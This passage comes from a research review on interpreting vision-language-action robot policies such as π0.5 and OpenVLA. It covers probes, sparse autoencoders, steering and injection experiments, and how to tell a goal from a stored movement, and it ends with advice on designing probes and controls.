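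These counts are probably too low. The LIBERO classifier has $\beta_0=-4.20$, $\beta_1=1.89$ and $\beta_2=1.80$. For a feature that switches on exactly once in every episode, $o = c = 1$, and these terms add up to $-0.51$. If its activity is weak and brief, the other two terms add little and the probability is about 0.38, so the classifier labels the feature memorised even though it appears in every episode. Swann and colleagues report that the classifier also labelled as memorised a feature that was active near the start of 73 percent of episodes, apparently because the arm was in its home position.

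Many of the general features they describe follow the phases of a task. One is active when the gripper grasps an object and when it puts the object down. Another is active while the gripper carries the object, and grows stronger as the object nears its destination. A feature in the DROID version responds about twice as strongly when the gripper pinches something thin, such as the edge of a plate, as when it grasps a can or a block. It resembles the neurons in area F5 that respond most strongly to a particular grip.

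The researchers steered two of the LIBERO features in three tasks each. When they strengthened a feature normally active just before a grasp, the arm went to the right object and hovered above it. When they strengthened the carrying feature, the arm skipped the grasp and went straight to the destination, once pushing the basket out of the way. These results fit the labels well, but many other features with equally clear patterns had little or no predictable effect.

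The effect of steering also depended on the layer. Adding random feature directions at the last layer of π0.5's vision-language part had no effect on the arm, probably because the action expert doesn't use that layer's output. A probe could still find many concepts in that layer.

### Predicting changes in the scene

Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, avoided named concepts altogether. They tested whether OpenVLA's activity predicts how the scene will change. Let $e_t$ be the model's initial encoding of the scene at time $t$, averaged over image patches, and $a_t$ the activity at a later layer. They trained probes to predict

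$$e_{t+K} - e_t$$

from $a_t$, sometimes with $e_t$ as an additional input. One step ahead, the best probes reached an $R^2$ of only 0.09 to 0.18 on the four LIBERO suites they used. Thirty steps ahead, they reached 0.52 to 0.67, perhaps because single steps contain more noise than real change. Probes that received only $e_t$ did worse, so the later layers make some of this information easier to recover.

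Molinari and colleagues conclude that OpenVLA has an internal world model, but their evidence also fits a network that only encodes the arm's next movement. In a recorded episode, the scene changes mostly because the arm moves. If a layer's activity encodes that the hand is about to go left, a probe can predict much of the change from it, even if the network doesn't represent how that movement will affect the objects. A world model should also predict the results of actions that the arm doesn't take, as an affordance requires. The researchers didn't test such actions or change the layer's activity to see how the arm would respond.

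### Which activity reaches the arm

A concept can influence the arm only if the movement-generating part of the model receives it. Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) studied how information reaches that part in *VLA-Trace* by blocking attention between groups of tokens. They first blocked attention between the image and the instruction while the model processed its inputs. In separate tests, they blocked attention from the action tokens to either the image or the instruction. The table gives success rates in percent, from 200 runs per suite.

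| Blocked route | π0.5, LIBERO-Goal | π0.5, LIBERO-Object | OpenVLA, LIBERO-Goal | OpenVLA, LIBERO-Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0 | 99.5 | 74.5 | 74.0 |
| Between image and instruction | 11.5 | 71.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| From actions to instruction | 96.5 | 98.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| From actions to image | 4.0 | 0.0 | 16.0 | 32.5 |

In these two suites, π0.5's action tokens don't need direct access to the instruction. But when the instruction couldn't affect the image tokens either, success on LIBERO-Goal collapsed. The drop was much smaller on LIBERO-Object, as we would expect if the scene's layout already reveals the task. These results agree with Zhang and colleagues' finding that an object's name helps π0.5 through the image tokens. A researcher looking for what controls π0.5 should therefore probe the image tokens first. In a suite of longer tasks, however, blocking the action tokens'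 direct access to the instruction cut success from 93.5 to 39.0 percent.

The zeros for OpenVLA don't prove that the model depends on what the instruction means. Its prompt comes after the image, and each token can receive information only from earlier tokens. The prompt tokens can therefore contain information about the scene, and blocking them may remove that information as well as the words.

Shi and colleagues also hid parts of the camera image. Hiding the target object reduced π0.5's success by an average of 76 percentage points. Hiding the gripper also did a lot of harm, but hiding the rest of the arm did much less. The policy evidently needs to see both the object and the gripper, perhaps because it represents where one is relative to the other.

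### Do these models represent affordances?

None of these probing studies labelled whether the robot could grasp an object, open a container or rest something on a surface. Lu and colleagues' "open" label records that a drawer is open now, not whether the arm could open it. Their "on" label records that a plate is supporting a bowl, not whether it could support one. In Buurmeijer and colleagues' experiment, the arm could use either grasp on the mug, and the label recorded which one it used.

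The best candidate is one of Swann and colleagues' features in the DROID version of π0.5. It is active when the wrist camera shows the target between the open jaws of the gripper. It is sometimes also active early in an episode, when the gripper passes over other objects. Swann and colleagues call these activations spurious, but other objects should activate the feature if it represents "the gripper could close around this". It could instead represent only that something is between the jaws. A box wider than the open gripper would help to tell these two readings apart, because part of it could be between the jaws even though the gripper couldn't close around it.

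Another feature's activity fits "there is a lid here" or "this task involves a lid" better than the affordance "the lid is graspable". Swann and colleagues describe the feature as active when the arm grasps a lid, whether the lid is metal, glass or paper. It was active in 116 of the 135 episodes with "lid" in the instruction. But each activation lasted 99 percent of the episode on average, so the feature must have been active well before the gripper reached the lid.

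Attention maps have led researchers to opposite conclusions. Shi and colleagues compared the tenth of image patches that received the most attention with the regions occupied by the target object and the robot. In π0.5, the overlap score was about 0.14 for the object alone and 0.22 for the object and robot together. They concluded that attention goes to regions of interaction, including affordances. But a larger region gets a higher score even by chance. If the patches were random and the region covered a fraction $m$ of the image, the expected score would be roughly

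$$\frac{0.1\,m}{0.1 + 0.9\,m},$$

which is 0.03 for a twentieth of the image and 0.07 for a fifth. The size of the region could therefore explain at least part of the difference.

Kong, Su and colleagues (2026), in *AffordVLA*, also looked at attention and concluded that current VLAs don't perceive affordances. They observed that attention spreads over whole objects and the background, and that a robot may recognise a skillet but grasp it by the body instead of the handle. However, neither attention to the whole skillet nor a bad grasp shows that the network fails to distinguish the handle.

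### Training models on affordances

Some researchers add affordances to a VLA's training instead of looking for them in an existing model. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *CoA-VLA*, trained a model to generate four kinds of description before it acts:

- which object to handle and where it is
- which part of the object to grasp
- where to put it
- a path that avoids collisions

The model gives the four descriptions as text and as marks on the camera image, and omits those it no longer needs, such as the grasping point once it has picked the object up. The researchers report that the model outperformed OpenVLA and two other policies on LIBERO. They call all four descriptions affordances, but the first is just an object category and a place, so the gain can't be credited to affordances alone.

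Kong and colleagues' AffordVLA learns from a separate "teacher" during training and needs no affordance descriptions when it runs. In the teacher, a vision-language model uses the instruction and image to name a part, such as "hammer handle", and an image model then computes features that emphasise that part. AffordVLA learns to make its own visual features similar to the teacher's. The researchers report that it beat the best earlier model on RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark, by 20.5 percent in the easy setting and 12.8 percent in the hard one.

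The teacher receives the image and the instruction but no description of the gripper, so it would select the same handle whether or not the robot could grip it. AffordVLA therefore learns something closer to "the part people use for this task" than to an affordance for a particular robot.

A model can have a concept and make little use of it, so such gains don't show that ordinary VLAs lack affordance concepts. Buurmeijer and colleagues raised π0.5's share of mug-handle grasps from 14 to 74 percent by steering, without changing any of the model's weights, so whatever distinction the grasp requires must already have been available. If someone had achieved the same improvement by training the model with labels for mug handles, we might have concluded that the original model couldn't tell a handle from a rim.

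Extra training targets can also help for reasons largely unrelated to affordances. Kong and colleagues mention earlier VLAs that improved when researchers aligned the models' visual features with three-dimensional geometry or with encodings of future images. Any of these targets might help just by making the visual features less dependent on irrelevant details. A direct test would probe the same model before and after affordance training to check whether the training made the affordance easier to read or only gave it more influence on the arm.

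### The concepts researchers looked for

The concepts that researchers have reported closely match the ones they set out to find:

| Study | How the researchers chose concepts | What they reported | Did changing activity change behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Facts for a reasoning program | Relations and subgoals | Not tested |
| Häon and colleagues | Words that value vectors favour | Speed and height | Yes for "low" and "slow", hardly for "high" and "fast" |
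| Buurmeijer and colleagues | Measured movements and the outcomes of runs | Positions, movements, grasps and object choices | Yes |
| Swann and colleagues | Events and visual states that match a feature | Phases of a task and types of grasp | Yes for two features, unreliably for many others |
| Molinari and colleagues | Changes in the scene's encoding | Predictable changes | Not tested |

Unlike the researchers who studied Othello and Sokoban, none of these groups set out to compare rival vocabularies for the same thing on the same activity. They succeeded in reading many kinds of concept, which is unsurprising in networks with thousands of numbers per token, but their results don't show which kind best describes how a VLA organises what it sees.

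SAEs don't avoid the problem, because people still decide which features count as interpretable. Swann and colleagues, whose project page recommends SAEs for exploring a model when labels aren't available, required a feature to match an event or a visual state. Their classifier then favoured features that switch on several times in an episode, as a grasping feature does when the arm moves two objects. A feature for "this cupboard can be opened" would probably stay active while the cupboard was in view, so the classifier would tend to label it memorised unless cupboards were common. A search that begins with events, as in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), is also likely to favour features like the grasping one.

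Averaging over tokens may hide affordances too. A scene can contain one object the gripper could grasp and another it couldn't, and the average doesn't record which image patches belong to which object. Swann and colleagues trained some SAEs that kept the instruction's tokens separate, and found a feature that responded to the nouns but not to the verbs or the images. However, these SAEs still averaged over all the patches from each camera.

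Lu and colleagues' method would have excluded many affordances even if they had labeled them. In their tasks, the robot and most of the objects never changed, so a label such as "this arm can open the drawer" would have been almost always true or almost always false. They filtered out all such labels before training any probes.

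## Telling a goal from a stored movement

Distinguishing a goal from a stored movement requires changing the circumstances or the available means, because a robot arm that replays one recorded path can succeed whenever nothing has moved.

Let $c$ be the circumstances of a run, including where the objects stand, how the arm starts and which gripper it has. Let $m(c)$ be the movement the policy makes and $s(c)$ the state of the world at the end. Over a range of circumstances $C$ in which the task is possible, an outcome $g$ is the policy's goal if

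$$g(s(c)) = 1 \ \text{ for nearly all } c \in C, \ \text{ while } m(c) \text{ varies with } c.$$

With a motor program, the movement $m(c)$ hardly varies with the circumstances $c$, and $g$ comes about only when the circumstances suit the movement. The target object is the one the hand reaches for wherever that object is placed. An intention lasts through time, so testing for one requires changing something during the run, such as pushing the milk carton aside while the arm is reaching. If the arm follows the carton, it has kept its intention to fetch the milk. An arm that switches to the ketchup because the ketchup is now nearer may have had a target at every moment, but it had no lasting intention to fetch the milk.

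It helps to add a stored place, because a policy can head for a fixed spot on the table without repeating a fixed movement:

| Change | Stored movement | Stored place | Milk as target | Milk in basket as goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The arm starts further left | Closes too far left | Reaches the milk | Reaches the milk | Delivers the milk |
| The milk stands elsewhere | Closes on air | Closes on air | Reaches the milk | Delivers the milk |
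| The basket stands elsewhere | Misses the basket | Misses the basket | Reaches the milk, may miss the basket | Delivers the milk |

Grant and colleagues describe a policy that put a can of soup in a basket on command, but put it on the floor after they moved the basket five centimetres. Over that small range, "soup in the basket" was not its goal. They hadn't moved the soup, so the policy may not have been targeting it either.

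### Moving the object

Zhou and colleagues applied this kind of test in LIBERO-PRO by changing where objects start. OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded, and π0.5 succeeded at most 38 percent of the time in any suite. When they increased the displacement gradually, the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero beyond 0.2 simulator units, and that of π0.5 beyond about 0.4. The robot's hand tended to go to the object's old position.

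Zhang and colleagues moved three objects in LIBERO-Goal and left their usual places empty. Success rates don't show whether the gripper in a failed run went to the object's old place or found the object and fumbled, so the team also recorded which object the gripper first closed on. The table gives percentages of runs and includes OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA that outputs continuous movements.

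| Distance moved | π0.5 reached it | π0.5 completed the task | π0 reached it | OpenVLA-OFT reached it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 cm | 100.0 | 47.5 | 42.5 | 5.0 |
| 20 to 30 cm | 55.0 | 57.5 | 0.0 | 2.5 |
| Over 30 cm | 24.0 | 6.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

A run can succeed even after a wrong first grasp. For these objects, π0.5 has a target over short distances but mostly lacks one over long distances. Whether this policy has a goal or a stored movement therefore depends on the range $C$ we specify.

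The size of the loss also depends on the kind of change. Fei and colleagues found much smaller losses from the layout changes in LIBERO-Plus, where π0's success rate fell from 94.2 to 70.4 percent and OpenVLA-OFT's from 97.1 to 77.1. But these changes include both moved targets and extra objects. When Fei and colleagues separated the two, π0 and four other models lost little from extra objects and much more from moved targets. A policy that replays a stored path also ignores extra objects, so ignoring them is not evidence that a policy has a target. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, π0's gripper first closed on the right object in 90.4 percent of LIBERO-Plus layout runs, but never in the LIBERO-PRO runs that swapped the requested grocery with another.

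A policy that fails the test may still represent the target. Zhang and colleagues used the two routes they had found in π0.5, the helpful one through the image tokens and the misleading one straight to the action tokens, to correct the expert's predicted direction of change, $v$, at every step:

$$\tilde v = v + a\,v_g - b\,v_d,$$

where $v_g$ is the part of $v$ that disappears when the image tokens can't read the object names, and $v_d$ the part that disappears when the action tokens can't read the instruction. With $a=5$ and $b=1$, the arm reached the swapped groceries in 52.6 percent of runs, up from 22.0. For the milk, the count rose from 0 to 46 of 50. The correction used no new training and no information about where the milk was, so the policy must already have been able to locate it. The method didn't help with the barbecue sauce, whose name drew little attention to the right bottle.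 The uncorrected arm never reached the milk and did poorly with the sauce, but for different reasons.

Lack of skill is another possible reason. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a model that lost 21.3 percentage points under LIBERO-Plus layout changes, and attributes this to an action expert that adapts poorly to unfamiliar placements. Training can reduce the problem. The policy in *RageVLA* learned from scenes with randomly placed objects, and its success declined much more slowly with distance than π0.5's.

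### Three levels of intention

*The phenomenology of action* (Pacherie, 2008) divides human intentions into three levels. A distal intention, such as to buy milk after work, describes an action in concepts, leaves most details open, and can be formed long before the person acts. A proximal intention ties the plan to the present situation, such as taking this carton from this shelf now. A motor intention sets the grip and the path, and represents the carton's position as the movement needed to reach it. All three remain active during the action. The distal intention keeps the action in line with the overall plan and limits side effects, the proximal intention adjusts it to what the person perceives, and the motor intention makes fast corrections.

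Unlike a motor program, a motor intention can follow a moving target. Pacherie cites an experiment by Pisella, Arzi and Rossetti in which people pointed at a green target that sometimes jumped, changed colour or did both as their hand started to move. They were told to follow a jump but to stop if the colour changed. When both happened, they made very fast corrections towards the new position, even though they had planned to stop. Motor intentions also depend on what the person will do next, since people grasp a cup differently to drink from it than to turn it upside down.

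Some philosophers doubt that these states are intentions. Brozzo, in *Motor Intentions*, argues that some of them breach constraints that intentions should meet. Butterfill and Sinigaglia (2014), in *Intention and Motor Representation in Purposive Action*, resist treating motor representation as merely a variety of intention. A researcher who probes a robot can leave that dispute open, but should know which level a probe addresses:

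| Level | What it settles in the milk case | Probes that address it |
|---|---|---|
| Distal | The milk should end up in the basket | Instruction tokens, for the named object or the type of prompt |
| Proximal | That carton, at that spot, now | Image patches, for the requested object; labels for the object the arm goes on to grasp |
| Motor | The grip, the path and the speed | Labels for upcoming movements, hand position or height |

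A probe on the instruction tokens addresses the distal level only in a weak sense, because it recovers the instruction the policy received. Jiang and colleagues showed that the policy may not act on that instruction.

Another difficulty, at the proximal level, is that π0.5 carries no activity over from one stretch of movement to the next. It computes each stretch from the current images, the instruction and fresh noise, so it can keep a commitment only by making the same choice again from new images. Suppose a probe reads "milk" during one stretch and "ketchup" during the next, and the arm changes course each time. Both readings would be right about the arm's current target, but the policy would have no intention that lasted through the run.

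### Movements that every policy encodes

An obvious objection to describing networks in terms of action is that such descriptions collapse into predictions of the next movement. Every policy must encode that movement somewhere, because it has to output it. Near the end of a network, the output is often close to a weighted sum of the last layer's activity $h$,

$$a \approx U h + d,$$

so a linear probe for movement only has to rediscover $U$. Grant and colleagues' probes predicted π0.5's movements with an $R^2$ of 0.97 to 0.98, and the policy failed when they removed the directions that the probes used. We would expect both results from any working policy, whether it pursues goals or replays paths.

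The objection holds for labels that describe the next movement, but not for every label about action. We learn something new about a policy from an action label when the label can stay the same while the next movement changes. For example, "The milk will end up in the basket" can be true of two runs in which the hand moves in opposite directions, and false of a third that begins exactly like one of them. The monkey neurons that responded alike to ordinary and reversed pliers tracked what this kind of label describes. In Sokoban, probes for the figure's next ten moves detected little, while probes for where the boxes would go detected a plan.

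### Replaying one task's activity during another

Grant and colleagues' injection experiment seems to show that VLAs contain only stored movements. When activity from task A was pasted into its action expert during task B, π0.5 followed task A's movements in 99.6 percent of episodes, compared with 52.1 percent for SmolVLA and 57.0 percent for GR00T N1.5.

The score behind these figures compares the direction of each injected movement $a_t^{\text{inj}}$ with the directions of the movements in the two original runs:

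$$\Delta_t = \cos\!\big(a_t^{\text{inj}}, a_t^{A}\big) - \cos\!\big(a_t^{\text{inj}}, a_t^{B}\big).$$

If $\Delta_t$ is above 0.05, the movement counts as following task A, and if it is below $-0.05$, as following task B. The score leaves out everything in between as a tie. This barely matters for π0.5, where only 0.3 percent of steps were ties, but it matters a great deal for other models:

| Model | Followed task A, ties left out (%) | Followed task A, ties included (%) | Completed task B (%) |
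|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.6 | 99.6 | 2.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4 | 77.9 | 5.0 |
| X-VLA | 99.8 | 39.5 | 0.0 |

For X-VLA, 60 percent of steps were ties, so the impressive 99.8 percent describes the other 40 percent.

The figures for SmolVLA and GR00T are hard to interpret for other reasons. If injection merely throws the arm off course, the arm's movements will resemble each task about equally often. When Grant and colleagues injected random vectors into π0.5 and included ties, the movements were closer to task A in 45.5 percent of 200 episodes. GR00T's 57.0 percent may therefore mean that injection mostly disrupted its movements. When they compared the hand's velocity instead, GR00T's figure was 6.7 percent. SmolVLA's 52.1 percent is the average of 78.6 percent for injection into its action expert and 25.6 percent for injection into its vision-language part. The π0.5 figure comes from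 its action expert alone, so 78.6 percent is the fairer comparison, and the difference between the two models is much smaller than it appears from SmolVLA's average.

The score also depends little on the order of the steps, although a motor program is a pattern in time. When Grant and colleagues shuffled the recorded steps before injecting them into π0.5, the movements still followed task A in 87.0 percent of 54 episodes, compared with 100 percent in the original order. The score evidently reflects mostly the hand's general direction of movement. A separate comparison of the whole path supports the main result better. The hand's path was closer in shape to task A's than to task B's in 87.0 percent of 338 episodes.

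The researchers repeated the experiment on a physical arm with two tasks, stacking blocks and putting a soft toy in a bowl. When they injected the stacking activity, the arm stacked the blocks in all 26 runs, although the instruction was to move the toy. When they injected the toy activity and gave the stacking instruction, it moved the toy in 18 of 26 runs and reached for it but failed to grip it in the other eight. Without injection, the arm never did the wrong task in 49 runs. With injection, it also went to the object's old position in all 50 runs in which the researchers had moved the object. After they swapped two blocks, it stacked them smoothly in the wrong order.

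### Why the arm had to go to the old position

The 50 out of 50 looks like the clearest sign of a stored movement, but it follows almost entirely from how the injection works. In the original run of task A, the expert's predicted directions of change turned the noise $\epsilon_A$ into the movement $a_A$, so they added up to $a_A - \epsilon_A$. Overwriting the expert's last two layers fixes the predictions at their recorded values. Starting from new noise $\epsilon_B$, the result is

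$$\epsilon_B + (a_A - \epsilon_A) = a_A + (\epsilon_B - \epsilon_A).$$

On the physical arm, Grant and colleagues reused the original noise, so $\epsilon_B = \epsilon_A$ and the output is $a_A$ regardless of the camera input. They checked this in simulation and got an exact match.

The experiment therefore changes the scene while preventing the scene from affecting the movement. Only the runs without injection test for a goal, and in those the arm reached for the moved object. Grant and colleagues accept that the fixed position is a property of the injected activity. But they also conclude that fine-tuned VLAs in general learn motor programs bound to coordinates, and the displacement results are much better evidence for that than the injections.

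Partial injection is more informative because it lets the present scene influence the movement. The researchers mixed recorded and live activity in 35 episodes at each strength. At a quarter strength, the arm followed task A in 4 episodes and still completed task B in 19. At half strength, it followed task A in 34. If the live activity had steered the arm firmly towards task B's object, we might have expected a more even split between the two tasks. This is some evidence that the late layers don't pull the arm back once it has gone off course, though it comes from only seven pairs of tasks.

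A classifier could tell four tasks apart with 71.9 percent accuracy from just 20 of the expert's 1,024 dimensions. Copying only these dimensions from task A into task B at layer 17 left task B's success at 100 percent for three of five pairs. So the late activity contains information about the task, but changing that information on its own doesn't change what the arm does.

### Choosing a task in the vision-language part

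When told "do not" do a task, π0.5 did it even more often than under the normal instruction (86.7 percent). The result shows that the words cued a familiar task and the negation had no effect. This seems to show that π0.5 has no grasp of what people want from it, but it doesn't show whether π0.5 was pursuing a goal or repeating a stored movement. A person who misheard "don't fetch the milk" as "fetch the milk" would also do the opposite of what was asked, while still pursuing a goal.

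Grant and colleagues also changed the object's name and found that the hand's final position didn't depend on it ($p=0.247$ over 220 LIBERO-Object runs). They conclude that π0.5 doesn't use the name to decide where to go. The final position is a poor test of this conclusion because every LIBERO-Object task ends at the basket, so an arm that fetched a different grocery each time would still finish in nearly the same place.

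Another of their experiments gives better evidence about how a policy selects a task. In scenes that offered several possible tasks, they replaced the instruction with filler words of the same length, then edited one layer of the policy's vision-language part. For π0.5, they took the average difference in activity between the real instruction and the filler, and added it as a single direction at the instruction tokens. The policy then completed the chosen task in 113 of 150 runs, compared with 12 with the filler alone, 6 with a random direction of the same size and 139 with the real instruction.

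Similar edits restored the chosen task in SmolVLA (26 of 50 runs, up from none), X-VLA (50 of 90, up from 2) and GR00T (93 of 100, up from 3), but in these models the edit had to differ at each token. The edits had little effect on OpenVLA-OFT, which has no separate vision-language part.

These edits show that activity in the vision-language part can select a task, which reading the activity could not have shown. They don't show that the policy selects a goal. The researchers computed each edit from runs of the same task in the same scene, so it may trigger a stored movement. They also tested the edits only as a substitute for a missing instruction, without a competing instruction to override. If they moved the objects before applying an edit and the arm still delivered the right one, "goal" would be a better description of what the edit selects.

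### Which vocabulary fits which part

Names of tasks and objects are suitable concepts for reading the instruction tokens in the early layers of the vision-language part. π0.5 responded to the edit at layers 2 and 5, but not at layers 9 and 13 in a pilot. "Which of the trained tasks to do" may describe this activity better than "milk", because each edit restored a whole task. Nobody tested whether an edit's effect would carry over to another task with the same object.

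At the image tokens, the best label seems to be one that combines a role with a place, such as "the requested thing is here". Zhang and colleagues replaced only the object's name in the instruction and measured how much each image token changed. In π0.5, tokens on the two named objects changed 1.6 to 1.9 times as much as those showing neither object. In π0, they changed only about half as much. This label therefore fits π0.5 better than π0, even though the two models have similar designs.

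Concepts for the late layers of the action expert should describe movement, but the researcher still has to choose a frame of reference. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) points out that similar intended interactions can require very different movements when the coordinates are fixed to the world. For example, "move three centimetres towards the carton" is the same instruction to the hand wherever the carton stands, but its description in table coordinates changes with the carton's position. Labelling movements in both frames would help show whether an expert has learned to approach objects or to move to fixed positions.

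The division between the parts isn't clean, because both contain information about the task in π0.5. A classifier identified the task with up to 76.4 percent accuracy from the vision-language part and up to 66.4 percent from the expert. In SmolVLA, however, injecting activity into the expert sent the arm to the wrong place, while injecting it into the vision-language part mostly made the arm stall. This supports a difference in function between the parts, at least in SmolVLA.

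Affordances are the hardest to locate, partly because the gripper stayed the same in most of these experiments. The layers where the expert first takes in the image tokens are a reasonable place to look, because the policy could use them to combine what is on the table with what the arm can do.

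## Designing probes for goals and intentions

If the gripper never changes, the labels "graspable" and "narrower than eight centimetres" can apply to the same objects in every run. Likewise, if the objects are always in the same places, "milk" and "the table's centre" can describe the same target. A researcher therefore needs to decide which descriptions of the goal are worth distinguishing, and build scenes in which only one applies, before recording any activity.

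### Rival descriptions of a goal

The procedure starts with a list of things the policy might be pursuing, each precise enough to label a run. If the instruction is to put the milk in the basket, the list could be:

| Vocabulary | Label for one run |
|---|---|
| Object category | The instruction names the milk |
| Current place | The named object stands at place 4 |
| Remembered place | The named object stood at place 1 in training |
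| Affordance | The gripper can close around the object at place 4 |
| Next grasp | The gripper will close at place 4 |
| Outcome | The milk will end up in the basket |

A simulator can supply the first four labels before the arm moves. The last two come closest to an intention and a goal. They depend on what the arm does later, so they have to come from completed runs, as Bush and colleagues' labels for Sokoban did.

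Listing the candidate labels first makes it harder to settle for whichever one happens to score well. If the first researchers to probe Othello-GPT had listed "mine" as well as "black", they could have found in the same experiment that "mine" was the better label.

The researcher also needs to predict what the arm will do under each description, because probe accuracy can't distinguish every pair of descriptions. "The instruction names the milk" and "the named object stood at place 1 in training" are true of the same runs, however the table is arranged. The researcher can tell them apart only by moving the milk and watching whether the arm goes to the carton or to place 1.

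### Six objects in six places

Suppose a table has six marked places and six groceries, and each grocery stayed in the same place throughout training. (The numbers here are invented.) A probe predicts the requested grocery with 100 percent accuracy in the six familiar scenes. A probe for that grocery's place would be equally accurate and could have the same weights, because "milk" and "place 1" label the same runs.

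To separate the two, the researcher moves every grocery along by one place, and repeats this until there are six arrangements. Giving each of the six instructions in each arrangement produces 36 scenes, in which every grocery is the requested one once at every place. The researcher can then test the old probes on the 30 unfamiliar scenes:

| What the activity encodes | Object probe, 30 new scenes (%) | Place probe, 30 new scenes (%) |
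|---|---|---|
| Only which grocery is requested | 100 | 0 |
| Only where the requested grocery stands | 0 | 100 |

If the activity encodes both, the old probes could get any score, because they could have learned to use either one from the familiar scenes. The researcher should then train new probes on five of the arrangements and test them on the sixth. An object probe that actually uses place would do worse than chance on the sixth. The milk is never in that place in the five training arrangements, so the probe would have learned that whatever is there isn't the milk.

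Even when the requests are crossed, the arm's choices may not be. If the policy always takes whatever is at place 1, the grasped object varies but the grasped place doesn't, and labels for the next grasp can't be separated. After the runs, the researcher should count how often the arm grasped each grocery at each place and look for gaps. Runs in which the arm takes the wrong object are especially valuable because they separate the requested object from the chosen one.

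An affordance version needs two more changes. Suppose each grocery comes in a 6-centimetre and a 10-centimetre version, and the robot can wear a gripper that opens to 8 centimetres or one that opens to 11. That gives 144 scenes. "Narrow" and "graspable" disagree only in the 36 scenes where the large gripper is paired with a wide grocery. A probe that reads only width would still score 75 percent overall, so the researcher should report accuracy on those 36 scenes separately. The policy must also have trained with both grippers. Otherwise, a probe might fail only because the policy never trained with the new gripper.

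### Where and when to look

The best vocabulary may change from one part of a network to another. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) describes a test with two objects at opposite ends of a table. The researchers asked for one object and replaced the activity at a single site with activity from a run that asked for the other. The reach switched to the other object at each of three sites:

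- At the token for the noun, in an early layer, the edit changed which object the policy looked for.
- At the image tokens, in a middle layer, it changed where the policy perceived each object.
- At the token from which the action is read, in a late layer, it changed the target position.

Two researchers could therefore disagree about whether a policy represents "the banana" or "the left end of the table" because they probed different layers.

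Tokens should be kept separate wherever possible, since averaging can hide what individual tokens encode. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) trained their sparse autoencoders on every token separately and found many features whose names still fit in new runs. They argue that Swann and colleagues' averaging over tokens is part of the reason that team found mostly memorised features.

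Some parts of a model can be unsuitable for a given tool. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues replaced OpenVLA's activity with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it. At layers 0, 16 and 24, task success fell from 68 percent to almost zero, although the reconstructions accounted for 91 to nearly 100 percent of the variance. At layer 31 it fell to 34.8 percent. In π0.5, success stayed above 95 percent at every layer they tried. A researcher can run this check before interpreting any features. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability of Vision-Language-Action Models* sorts VLAs into seven types of architecture, which a researcher can use to see which borrowed assumptions fail for a particular design.

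The time of the reading matters because anyone can predict the target once the hand is nearly there. An intention should be readable earlier than the movement reveals it. Suppose that before the arm moves, a probe predicts which of the six places the gripper will close at in 80 percent of runs, and that two seconds later it gets 95 percent. If a baseline that receives only the hand's path so far gets 17 percent at the start and 95 percent after two seconds, only the early reading tells us anything new. (These numbers are invented too.)

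Even the early reading may come too late, because π0.5 generates a whole stretch of movement before it moves. In LIBERO, that stretch can last two and a half seconds and may end at the target. The baseline should therefore also receive the planned movement. A better test would be to have the probe predict something that happens after that stretch, such as whether the arm will put the milk in the basket or on a plate. Similarly, the monkey neurons that Fogassi and colleagues recorded fired differently during a grasp depending on what came afterwards.

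The random noise from which a flow-matching action expert starts limits how early a probe can read an intention. The vision-language part doesn't receive this noise, so its activity is the same each time a researcher restarts π0.5 from an identical scene with new noise. If the arm takes the milk in 70 percent of the restarts and the ketchup in the rest, no probe on the vision-language part can predict the choice correctly in more than 70 percent of them, because the policy hasn't made the choice yet. Restarting from the same state a few dozen times would show how much the choice depends on the action expert's noise.

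### Controls

A probe can score well because it has learned the task itself, with little help from the structure of the activity. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for this while probing a language model for parts of speech. They gave every distinct word a random label from the same 45 categories and kept that label wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn such labels only by memorising which word goes with which. They called the difference between the two scores selectivity:

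$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on random labels}.$$

A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real labels and 71.2 percent on the random ones, while a probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8. The hidden layer therefore added only 0.1 points on the real task but made the probe much more able to memorise. Hewitt and Liang also found that which layer of the model looks best can depend on the measure. The first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than the second (97.2 against 96.6 percent) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). Shrinking the probe's hidden layer to ten units made probes more selective, but dropout, the most popular way of restraining them, didn't do so consistently.

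For the grocery table, the researcher could give each of the 36 scenes a random label from one to six and keep it fixed when the scene is repeated. Even a linear probe would probably learn these labels perfectly, because a token in π0.5's vision-language part has 2,048 numbers, and a linear function can almost always fit any labels on 36 points in a space that large. An accuracy of 100 percent on the real labels would therefore show very little if the test runs use the same 36 scenes as the training runs. Holding out whole scenes fixes this, because the probe can't predict a random label for a scene that wasn't in its training data.

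*Probing via Prompting* (2022) points out a weakness in control tasks. Random labels don't guarantee that the network's activity lacks the information needed to predict them, because activity that identifies a word also determines the word's random label. The paper's method learned random labels with 74.48 percent accuracy, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on real parts of speech, so it looked unselective, although other tests suggested the opposite. Low selectivity is therefore a reason for caution about what the probe learned, but it doesn't prove that the network lacks the concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still presents control tasks as a standard check.

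A more specific control can test for a suspected confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states from a language model's written reasoning would help the model reach the answer when pasted in elsewhere. Earlier states helped more often, so a probe could do well by recovering a state's position. To test for this, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat these controls. On the grocery table, the equivalent is to shuffle the object labels only among runs with the same target place. If a probe trained on the real labels does no better than one trained on the shuffled labels, it was using place.

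Baselines show how much the policy's own processing adds. Let $b$ be something the policy received or is about to output, and $h$ the activity under study. The useful number is the gain

$$A(h, b) - A(b),$$

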